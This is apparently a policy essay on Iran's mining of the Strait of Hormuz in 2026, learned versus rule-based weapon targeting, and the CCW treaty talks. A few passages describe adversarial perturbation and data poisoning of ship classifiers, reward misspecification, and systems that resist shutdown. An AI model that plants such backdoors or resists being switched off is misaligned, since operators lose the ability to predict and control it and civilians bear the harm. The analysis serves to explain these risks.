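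The fighting slowed mine clearance. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, told Congress on May 12 that full-scale clearance was possible only in an "uncontested environment" (Fabey, *US Navy forces must wait for ‘uncontested environment’ to clear mines*). Iran signed a memorandum with the US on June 17 promising to remove its mines. The deal soon collapsed and Iran never removed them (Axios, *Trump: Mines fully removed from Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). American underwater drones kept scanning the main lanes, and divers, Navy SEALs and private contractors dealt with what the drones found.

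On August 25, President Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's "International Waters". Two days later Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said only that American forces had cleared the Traffic Separation Scheme, the established lanes for ships passing in each direction. Clearing those lanes had taken 138 days from the April announcement, so six months for the whole strait now looks like a reasonable estimate.

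#### Eleven mines among 200 objects

US officials told Axios in late August that crews had swept more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane, but only 11 were mines and "just a few" of those were properly deployed. Nearly all of the inspection work therefore went to objects that could not have exploded.

The figure comes from unnamed officials, and no outside body has confirmed it. It fits the May count of at least 10, but fits less well with Axios's report three days earlier that Iran had laid dozens of mines in that lane and that drones had located more than 100 suspicious objects. *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* (Harney, 2026) reports that America's allies privately estimated that Iran had laid 80 to 150 mines and doubted that the Americans had cleared them all. A person familiar with the American position called those numbers outdated.

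The allies may have overestimated the number of mines. But the strait could also have held many more than the 11 found in the main lane, if Iran laid the rest elsewhere or they drifted away. The count also doesn't show how many mines the searchers missed. If they found a hypothetical 90% of the mines in the lane, finding 11 would suggest that about one remained.

#### Cleared lanes and a cleared strait

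On the day of Cooper's announcement, the Joint Maritime Information Center, a multinational body that advises merchant ships, still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes. It also said that clearance and surveys were continuing throughout the strait (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). The warning is compatible with Cooper's statement, because a mine could drift into the lanes the day after crews had removed every mine they found there.

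A navy has good reason to clear lanes first, because ships need only a safe path. Savitz says the Navy does not have to remove every mine. But clearing a lane does not protect a captain who leaves it to avoid a collision, or a fisherman who never uses it.

A cleared lane may also need clearing again if an enemy lays more mines. On August 30, American forces struck two launchers on Iran's Larak Island that were about to fire mine-carrying rockets into the Strait of Hormuz, according to CENTCOM's account in Axios' *U.S. strikes Iran to prevent Hormuz mine threat* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 31, 2026* (2026) points out that rockets place mines less precisely than boats do, so any mines Iran lays by rocket would be harder to find later, even for Iran.

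#### Claims of new mines

Iran's military spokesman said on September 3 that its forces had laid more mines overnight along the "illicit routes" that American-protected ships use in the south of the strait. Anadolu's *Iran claims new naval mines laid in Strait of Hormuz* reports Tehran's claim that only its own forces know where the mines are. That claim is hard to reconcile with the American account from April, though Iran could have kept better records of the later mines. CENTCOM had already dismissed reports of tankers hitting mines as disinformation.

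In November the claims became almost daily. *IRGC says two oil tankers catch fire after hitting naval mines* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports the IRGC's claim that two tankers hit mines while sailing with their identities concealed and navigation systems off. The IRGC announced on December 1 that two more tankers had hit mines, and on December 3 that another had, according to News' *Iran says two oil tankers hit sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) and Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

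*Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reports that naval experts distrust these claims, and concludes that Iran exaggerates the danger from mines to tighten its grip on the strait. The Critical Threats Project, an American research group, has asked whether Iranian drones or cruise missiles, rather than mines, caused the explosions.

The Joint Maritime Information Center counted 17 tankers struck between early November and the end of the month, but said no official authority had confirmed Iran's claims about mines, according to IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. The latest confirmed strike at that point involved a projectile. CENTCOM maintained on November 30 that the main routes were clear, and said it had destroyed an Iranian drone boat on November 29 before it could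 lay any mines.

Each government has an interest in its own version, because fear of the southern route among shipowners helps Iran and hurts Washington. Close inspection of a damaged hull could often show whether a mine was responsible, since mines usually cause damage below the waterline. But Iran's recent statements did not name the tankers, so outsiders can't easily check its claims.

### The case for a simple and familiar weapon

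People who accept sea mines while worrying about newer autonomous weapons can point to more than a century of experience. A mine follows a rule that an officer can understand, and it doesn't roam in search of targets. Navies know how to clear mines, and laws govern their use. Mines are also cheap, which matters to a small country that has few other ways to stop an invasion fleet.

No official authority has confirmed the mine strikes that Iran claims in the Strait of Hormuz, while drones and missiles are known to have hit ships there. This is weak evidence that the mines were safe, because so few ships used the mined lanes. By the end of November, publicly trackable traffic through the strait was about 6% of normal.

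The mines in the Strait of Hormuz are stronger evidence against the argument that simple weapons are safer. A short rule makes it easier to predict how a mine will respond to a given ship, but people still need to know where the mine is and whether it works. Six months into the war, the Americans and their allies could not agree on whether any Iranian mines were left. Because the mines were simple, Iran could lay them from small boats, which makes accurate records less likely.

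The danger was familiar, but nobody was prepared to reopen the Strait of Hormuz quickly. Stimson Center's *Five Things to Know About Iranian Minelaying* quotes a 2009 CIA report that described an Iranian strategy of using "a few mines or the threat of mining" to deter shipping. The US Navy nevertheless retired most of its dedicated minesweepers before the newer systems had been proven able to clear the strait in wartime. Kevin Donegan, a retired vice admiral, defends that decision, saying that better technology was replacing the ships. But he told Fox News, in *U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz*, that when someone claims to have mined an area, "you have to go validate if that's even true, and that takes time."

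A false claim that a shipping lane is mined can therefore close it until somebody has searched it. Iran could reduce the danger from real mines by handing over whatever records it has, but it would lose the advantage of keeping shipowners uncertain about where the mines are.

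## How weapons that learn from data differ

Iran's mines, the Harpy and Aegis all select targets by criteria that people wrote. A learning-based weapon uses criteria derived from training on data instead. ARI, an American policy group, argued in April 2026 that this change is more urgent than autonomy itself, which some weapons have had for half a century.

### Telling a warship from a merchant ship

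To make a drone recognise warships, a navy's engineers could write a rule such as "treat a ship as a warship if it is 100 to 200 metres long, is moving faster than 18 knots and is not sending an AIS signal." AIS is a radio system that large merchant ships use to broadcast their identity and position.

A reviewer can find ships that this rule would misclassify just by reading it. A fast ferry with a broken AIS transmitter could meet all three conditions, while the rule would miss a frigate cruising at 12 knots. The reviewer can also ask the engineers why they chose 18 knots.

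The engineers could instead train a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories:

1. People collect pictures of ships, perhaps 50,000, and label each one "warship" or "merchant ship".
2. Engineers set up a neural network, a long calculation containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns the brightness of a picture's pixels into a single number, z, and then into a score between 0 and 1, using p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score near 1 stands for "warship".
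3. A training program compares each score with the label and calculates a penalty, which is −ln(p) for a warship and −ln(1 − p) for a merchant ship. A merchant ship that scores 0.1 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while one that scores 0.9 adds 2.3.
4. The program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times.
5. Engineers choose a threshold, such as 0.95, above which the drone treats a ship as a warship.

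The classifier may make far fewer mistakes than the rule, because pictures show gun turrets, cranes and stacked containers. But it contains no written rule such as "warships carry guns". Engineers can print out every weight and still not know which features the model uses to identify a warship. Software can show which parts of a picture most affected the model's score. This helps to explain that score but doesn't give engineers a criterion they can apply to the next picture.

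Training favours any pattern that lowers the penalty, even one that has nothing to do with warships. If most of the warship pictures came from naval bases and most of the merchant pictures from the open sea, the model might learn to recognise naval bases. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers usually check a model, by randomly splitting their data into one part for training and another for testing. This model would pass, because the test pictures would have the same backgrounds. It might then mistake a freighter moored beside a naval quay for a warship.

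| What a reviewer wants to know | Written rule | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What is the criterion? | The reviewer can read it | Nobody wrote one; there are only weights |
| Where did it come from? | The engineers' reasons for each limit | The pictures, the labels and the training program |
| Which ships will it get wrong? | Work through the conditions on paper, then test | Test many pictures and look for a pattern in the errors |
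| Why did it pick out this ship? | See which conditions the ship met | See which parts of the picture raised the score, often without a clear reason |

Weapons that learn from data differ only in degree from those that follow written rules. Aegis operators have had trouble understanding how written doctrine statements interact, and a small trained model with three inputs may be easier to follow than a program with thousands of rules.

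### Fixed models, models that keep learning, and mixtures

Engineers can stop training a model before they release it, so that its weights never change in use. The classifier then gives the same picture the same score every time, which makes it as deterministic as a mine. CEPA contrasts predictable automatic weapons with learning systems that constantly update their responses, but only models that keep learning after release do this. Around the end of 2023, CEPA saw no evidence that fully autonomous weapons of that kind were in use.

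A weapon that learned to classify ships in the field would need correct labels, and nobody would be there to supply them. If a drone sank a freighter and recorded it as a warship, it might learn to sink similar freighters. Two identical drones would also behave differently after a week in different places, so a test of one would no longer apply to the other. An enemy could influence what a drone learned by choosing what it encountered.

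The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so illegal under existing law, if learning can change how it works after activation in ways its user cannot foresee. That seems right for any weapon that can change its own targeting criteria. The commander approved the weapon as it was at launch, but by the time it strikes it may be applying criteria that nobody has tested.

Many designs could combine written rules with learned parts. A drone might have written limits on its area and flight time, a trained classifier for ships, and a written rule against attacking anything that sends an AIS signal. People can read the limits on area and time, but the instruction "attack warships in this area until noon" still depends on which ships the classifier labels as warships.

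A written rule can catch some of a classifier's mistakes. In a hypothetical case, a classifier mistakes 1% of merchant ships for warships, and a rule about length and speed fails to exclude 20% of merchant ships. If the errors are independent, both misidentify only 0.2% of merchant ships. But if the ships the classifier misidentifies are all large and fast, the rule catches none of them and the figure stays at 1%.

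### Do fixed rules keep operators in control?

Defenders of older weapons often argue roughly as follows, and CEPA takes at least the first two steps for mines and the Harpy:

1. The weapon's rules do not change after launch.
2. Its behaviour is therefore predictable.
3. Its operators therefore keep control of it.

The rules in a hand-programmed weapon mostly do not change, but neither do the weights of a fixed model, so this does not distinguish hand-programmed weapons from those that learn from data. A weapon can also change while its rules stay the same. The Patriot at Dhahran became less accurate with each hour it ran, though its program did not change, and a mine that breaks its cable applies the same rule in a new place.

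To predict a weapon's behaviour, people also have to know what it will encounter. In peacetime, perhaps 1% of the merchant ships that fit the length and speed limits in the warship rule have their AIS switched off. In a war, the share might rise to 60% as captains try to avoid attack (both figures are hypothetical). The same rule would then pick out 60 times as many of these merchant ships.

Interacting parts make prediction even harder. In the 2003 loss of the American F/A-18, a false track, the automatic mode and an order to get ready combined to launch a Patriot missile that the officer in charge had not meant to fire. ARI points out that engineers could trace the logic of accidents with older systems afterwards. This helps investigators, but such a combination is much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

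Someone who can predict what a weapon will do may still be unable to stop it. An officer may know exactly which readings will set off a mine but have no way to stop it as a ferry approaches. The Reaper that flew away from its airfield in May 2017 followed its stored plan correctly, but its crew had lost contact with it. Conversely, a crew can control a drone without understanding its classifier, as long as the drone waits for approval and the crew can see the target clearly.

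The argument is strongest for a simple weapon that runs briefly in an empty area while someone can still switch it off. In other conditions, a written rule still has one clear advantage, because an officer worried about ferries can check before launch how the rule applies to them.

### Problems that learning adds

**A learned classifier has no written criterion to review.** States that are party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must review whether each new weapon is lawful. The ICRC argues that the reviewer must be able to understand and predict how the weapon will work. A reviewer can check the warship rule by looking up the lengths and speeds of ferries, but has to test a classifier on pictures of ferries, fishing boats, floating cranes and so on. Fifty types of ship in five kinds of weather from four angles make 1,000 combinations. By the 3/n rule, showing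 that the error rate is below 1% for every combination would take about 300 error-free trials each, or 300,000 pictures. Computers can run that many trials, but people still have to obtain realistic pictures and think of the right types of ship.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A classifier with two possible answers, warship and merchant ship, has to score everything as one or the other. If the developers never included a floating crane in the training pictures, its tall metal structure might produce a z of 5 and a warship score of 0.993. That score means only that the picture fits the model's patterns for warships much better than those for merchant ships, not that the object is almost certainly a warship.

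ARI gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses machine learning to find objects in drone footage. At first, its image recognition had representative training data only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Americans used it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine at the start of Russia's invasion, they found it was not useful, and developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. The analysts who use Maven can notice when it fails, but nobody can do this for a searching weapon that is out of contact.

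Designers can add a second check that makes the weapon hold fire when a picture looks unlike the training data. This should catch some failures, though ARI doubts that either operators or current systems can do so consistently in real time.

Models can also become outdated during a war. Colijn and Podar warn that accuracy declines as the conflict becomes less like the training data, for example when an army changes its uniforms. They give no measurements from weapons, so the size of the decline is unclear. Written descriptions go out of date too, but an officer who hears that the enemy has started converting freighters into warships can see which line to change.

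**Deception.** Navies have long deceived each other's weapons, as minesweepers do when they imitate a ship's magnetic field. Models that learn from data add a new weakness, because a difference too small to matter to a person can change their answer. ARI cites researchers who put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit sign.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. It multiplies the brightness of each of 100,000 pixels by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights average 0.001 in size. If someone changes every pixel by 5% of full brightness, always in the direction that raises z, then z rises by

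100,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5.

A merchant ship's score rises from 0.08 (z = −2.5) to 0.92 because the tiny changes all push it in the same direction. Real networks are more complicated, and an enemy at sea cannot adjust every pixel in a drone's camera image, so physical changes like the tape on the stop sign are a more realistic threat.

An enemy might also tamper with the training data, which engineers call data poisoning. If it added pictures of warships with a certain deck marking and labelled them "merchant ship", the weapon might not attack any warship with that marking. Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because none of the test pictures would show the marking. ARI argues that people are needed to recognise such tricks. A supervisor can do so only if they see the picture in time and judge it without automation bias.

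**Badly chosen goals.** Some models are trained to choose actions that earn a high score, and they may learn to earn it in ways their designers did not intend. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that scores higher when it detects less gunfire, and that starts attacking building sites and fireworks because they are loud. They also worry about systems that resist being switched off. Whether these problems arise depends on which part of the weapon learns. Neither applies to a classifier that only scores pictures of ships.

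**Updates.** Retraining can change any of a model's weights, so a model can improve on average and still get worse at something important. For example, a model might make 300 errors on 10,000 test pictures. Retraining might correct 220 of them but introduce 120 new ones, leaving 200. If the new errors mostly involve hospital ships, the update has made the weapon more dangerous. Editing a line of a written rule can also have side effects, but it is usually easier to work out which ships the edit affects.

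The ICRC holds that any change in how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new legal review. Developers can run every recorded picture through a new model overnight, which is far cheaper than firing missiles again. But they have to keep some pictures out of training, because a model can score well on pictures it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

### The case that better recognition would spare civilians

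A trained model might tell a freighter from a troopship by the ship's shape or finer details of its sound, and could spare many vessels that a mine using a crude target description would hit.

A learned classifier could make fewer mistakes than a crude rule even if it performed badly in unfamiliar surroundings. If 1,000 merchant ships passed through a hypothetical strait, a crude rule with a 30% error rate would wrongly pick out 300 of them. A classifier with a 1% error rate would pick out 10, or 100 if unfamiliar ships and weather made it ten times worse. Whether such mistakes are a reason to reject learning-based weapons therefore depends partly on which weapon the navy would use instead.

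But the navy might respond to better recognition by using the weapon in busier places. In a strait with 40,000 merchant ships, the same 1% error rate would produce 400 mistakes, more than the crude rule made in the quieter strait. The ICRC already sees militaries using autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets and in more situations. ARI describes proposals to take learned targeting beyond air defence into cities.

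Nor can better recognition supply facts that no sensor measures, such as whether the war has ended.

Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. Neither Russia nor the ICRC supports its view with error rates. The ICRC's observation is a good reason to distrust promotional claims, but it doesn't show what effect recognition software had, because the harm also depends on what commanders choose to bomb and how often.

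A useful test would try both kinds of weapon on the same ships, in the region where the navy meant to use the weapons, and count the mistakes. General benchmark scores are a poor substitute. CEPA cited a score of 65% for the best object-detection model of its time on a popular benchmark. That score is three years old, and because it combines several kinds of error, it doesn't mean the model was right 65% of the time.

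### Learned recognition in drones and targeting

If investigators are right, a person chose the area for the July 2026 drone strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but software trained on data chose the object that the drone hit.

CEPA describes small explosive drones that use computer vision more narrowly, to lock on to a target before destroying it. If an operator picks the target and the software only follows it, the ICRC does not count the drone as an autonomous weapon. The software could still cause an accident by losing a tank behind some trees and then following a lorry instead.

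The Turkish Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with rotors, shows how hard it can be to establish what a drone did by itself. A UN report said it might have attacked forces in Libya autonomously in 2020. According to CEPA, the UN panel could offer no evidence for this, and the manufacturer later said the drone uses AI to identify and track targets but needs an operator to attack them. An engineer who worked on it told CEPA the same. The manufacturer had an interest in saying so, and an autonomous attack may leave much the same wreckage as one a person approved. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack.

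Learned recognition can also affect an attack without being on board the weapon. ARI cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's language model Claude within Maven during the 2026 war with Iran, and that AI helped them generate targets faster. ARI says that targeting errors occurred in the same operations but does not show that the AI caused any of them. The system is not an autonomous weapon, because it suggests targets and people decide. But their decisions may not protect anyone if the suggestions come faster than people can check them.

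ARI calls Maven the clearest example of automated recognition that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors. That is evidence for using the software to help people who can reject its answers, but weaker evidence for using it alone.

| Problem | Effect of replacing written rules with a trained model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crude target descriptions | Eased | The model can use details that nobody could put into a short rule, if it works in the place of use |
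| Surrender, nearby civilians, the end of a war | Mostly shared | Some signs are visible, but their meaning often isn't |
| Exposure over time and area | Shared, possibly worsened | Militaries may use the weapon in busier places |
| The same fault in every copy | Shared | Identical models make identical mistakes |
| Lost contact | Eased for the mission, shared for safety | The drone can find a target without help, but nobody can call it off |
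| Weapons that outlast their purpose | Shared | Recognising a ship does not show whether the war is over |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Worsened | The model can give a high score to something it has never met |
| Deception | Worsened | Small changes can reverse the answer |
| Supervision | Probably worsened | It is harder for crews to know which answers to doubt |
| Testing after an update | Worsened | Retraining can cause errors in unrelated cases |
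| A criterion that nobody wrote | New | Training produces weights instead of a readable rule |
| Poisoned training data | New | An enemy can create a fault before the weapon exists |
| Changes after activation | New | This applies only to models that keep learning in the field |

### Should rules treat the two kinds differently?

American policy mostly treats weapons that learn from data like other weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy uses a functional definition that applies however a weapon recognises its targets. ARI treated the January 25, 2023 version as current in April 2026. The directive singles out machine learning in one respect, naming it as a kind of change after which testers have to evaluate a weapon again.

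The directive excludes mines. It would cover a trained classifier in a drone that selects its own targets, but presumably not the same classifier in a mine, even though nobody can supervise the mine.

ARI wants Congress to go further and give people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. Its evidence for that figure includes a laboratory study of how quickly drivers understand a traffic scene. Identifying a doubtful aircraft can take much longer, and ARI calls five seconds a minimum that does not guarantee real oversight. Its other proposal, which fits learning-based weapons better, would require the seller of an AI system to document its training data, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon buys it. Maven's users would have learned from this that the model had been trained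 for a different part of the world, although the requirement would not produce a written criterion.

The ICRC proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons", so its approach covers old technology as well as new, but it names machine learning as a likely reason for a weapon to be too unpredictable to be allowed.

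The treaty's effect depends on what "explain" means. If users must explain every score, the treaty would rule out most image classifiers, including some that would help a weapon avoid hitting ferries. If users only need to know from good tests how the weapon performs in a particular place, a fixed classifier could pass. The weaker reading seems more sensible for fixed models, provided that the tests match the place and the period of use is short. A model that keeps changing how it recognizes targets during an attack should fail under either reading.

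Some states think existing law is enough. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. The law of war applies to every weapon, and the ICRC agrees that careful legal reviews should already lead to many of the limits it wants. But the ICRC points out that states disagree about what existing law requires. One country's private review does little to settle that disagreement.

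Building a treaty around machine learning would risk repeating a problem with the 1907 Hague Convention, whose literal wording does not cover influence mines because it names a particular technology. A treaty that limits area, duration, targets and the number of attacks for all autonomous weapons would stay relevant for longer. It could add duties for machine-learned components, such as keeping records of the training data and testing again after retraining.

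### The 2026 treaty talks

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair had stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. The definition therefore covers a weapon that selects its own targets within a class, even if people set the class.

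The agreed text is weaker than the drafts on the points that matter most for weapons that learn. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the same group, asked states to ensure that users could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph in the July draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Brazil and Cuba later said that the final text no longer referred to these qualities. Austria complained that a few delegations had made major changes at the last minute. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

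The experts also did not settle what should happen when a weapon changes. France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified systems and on limits to a system's ability to alter its own mission. The United States also said the review of modifications needed more work, and asked for more detail on how existing law applies. It did not say at that meeting that existing law was sufficient.

In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, A News reports. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 states wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

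The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts are due to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

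Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where one country cannot block a majority. They would probably get stronger wording there. But Singapore warned in September that binding rules would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons did not join.
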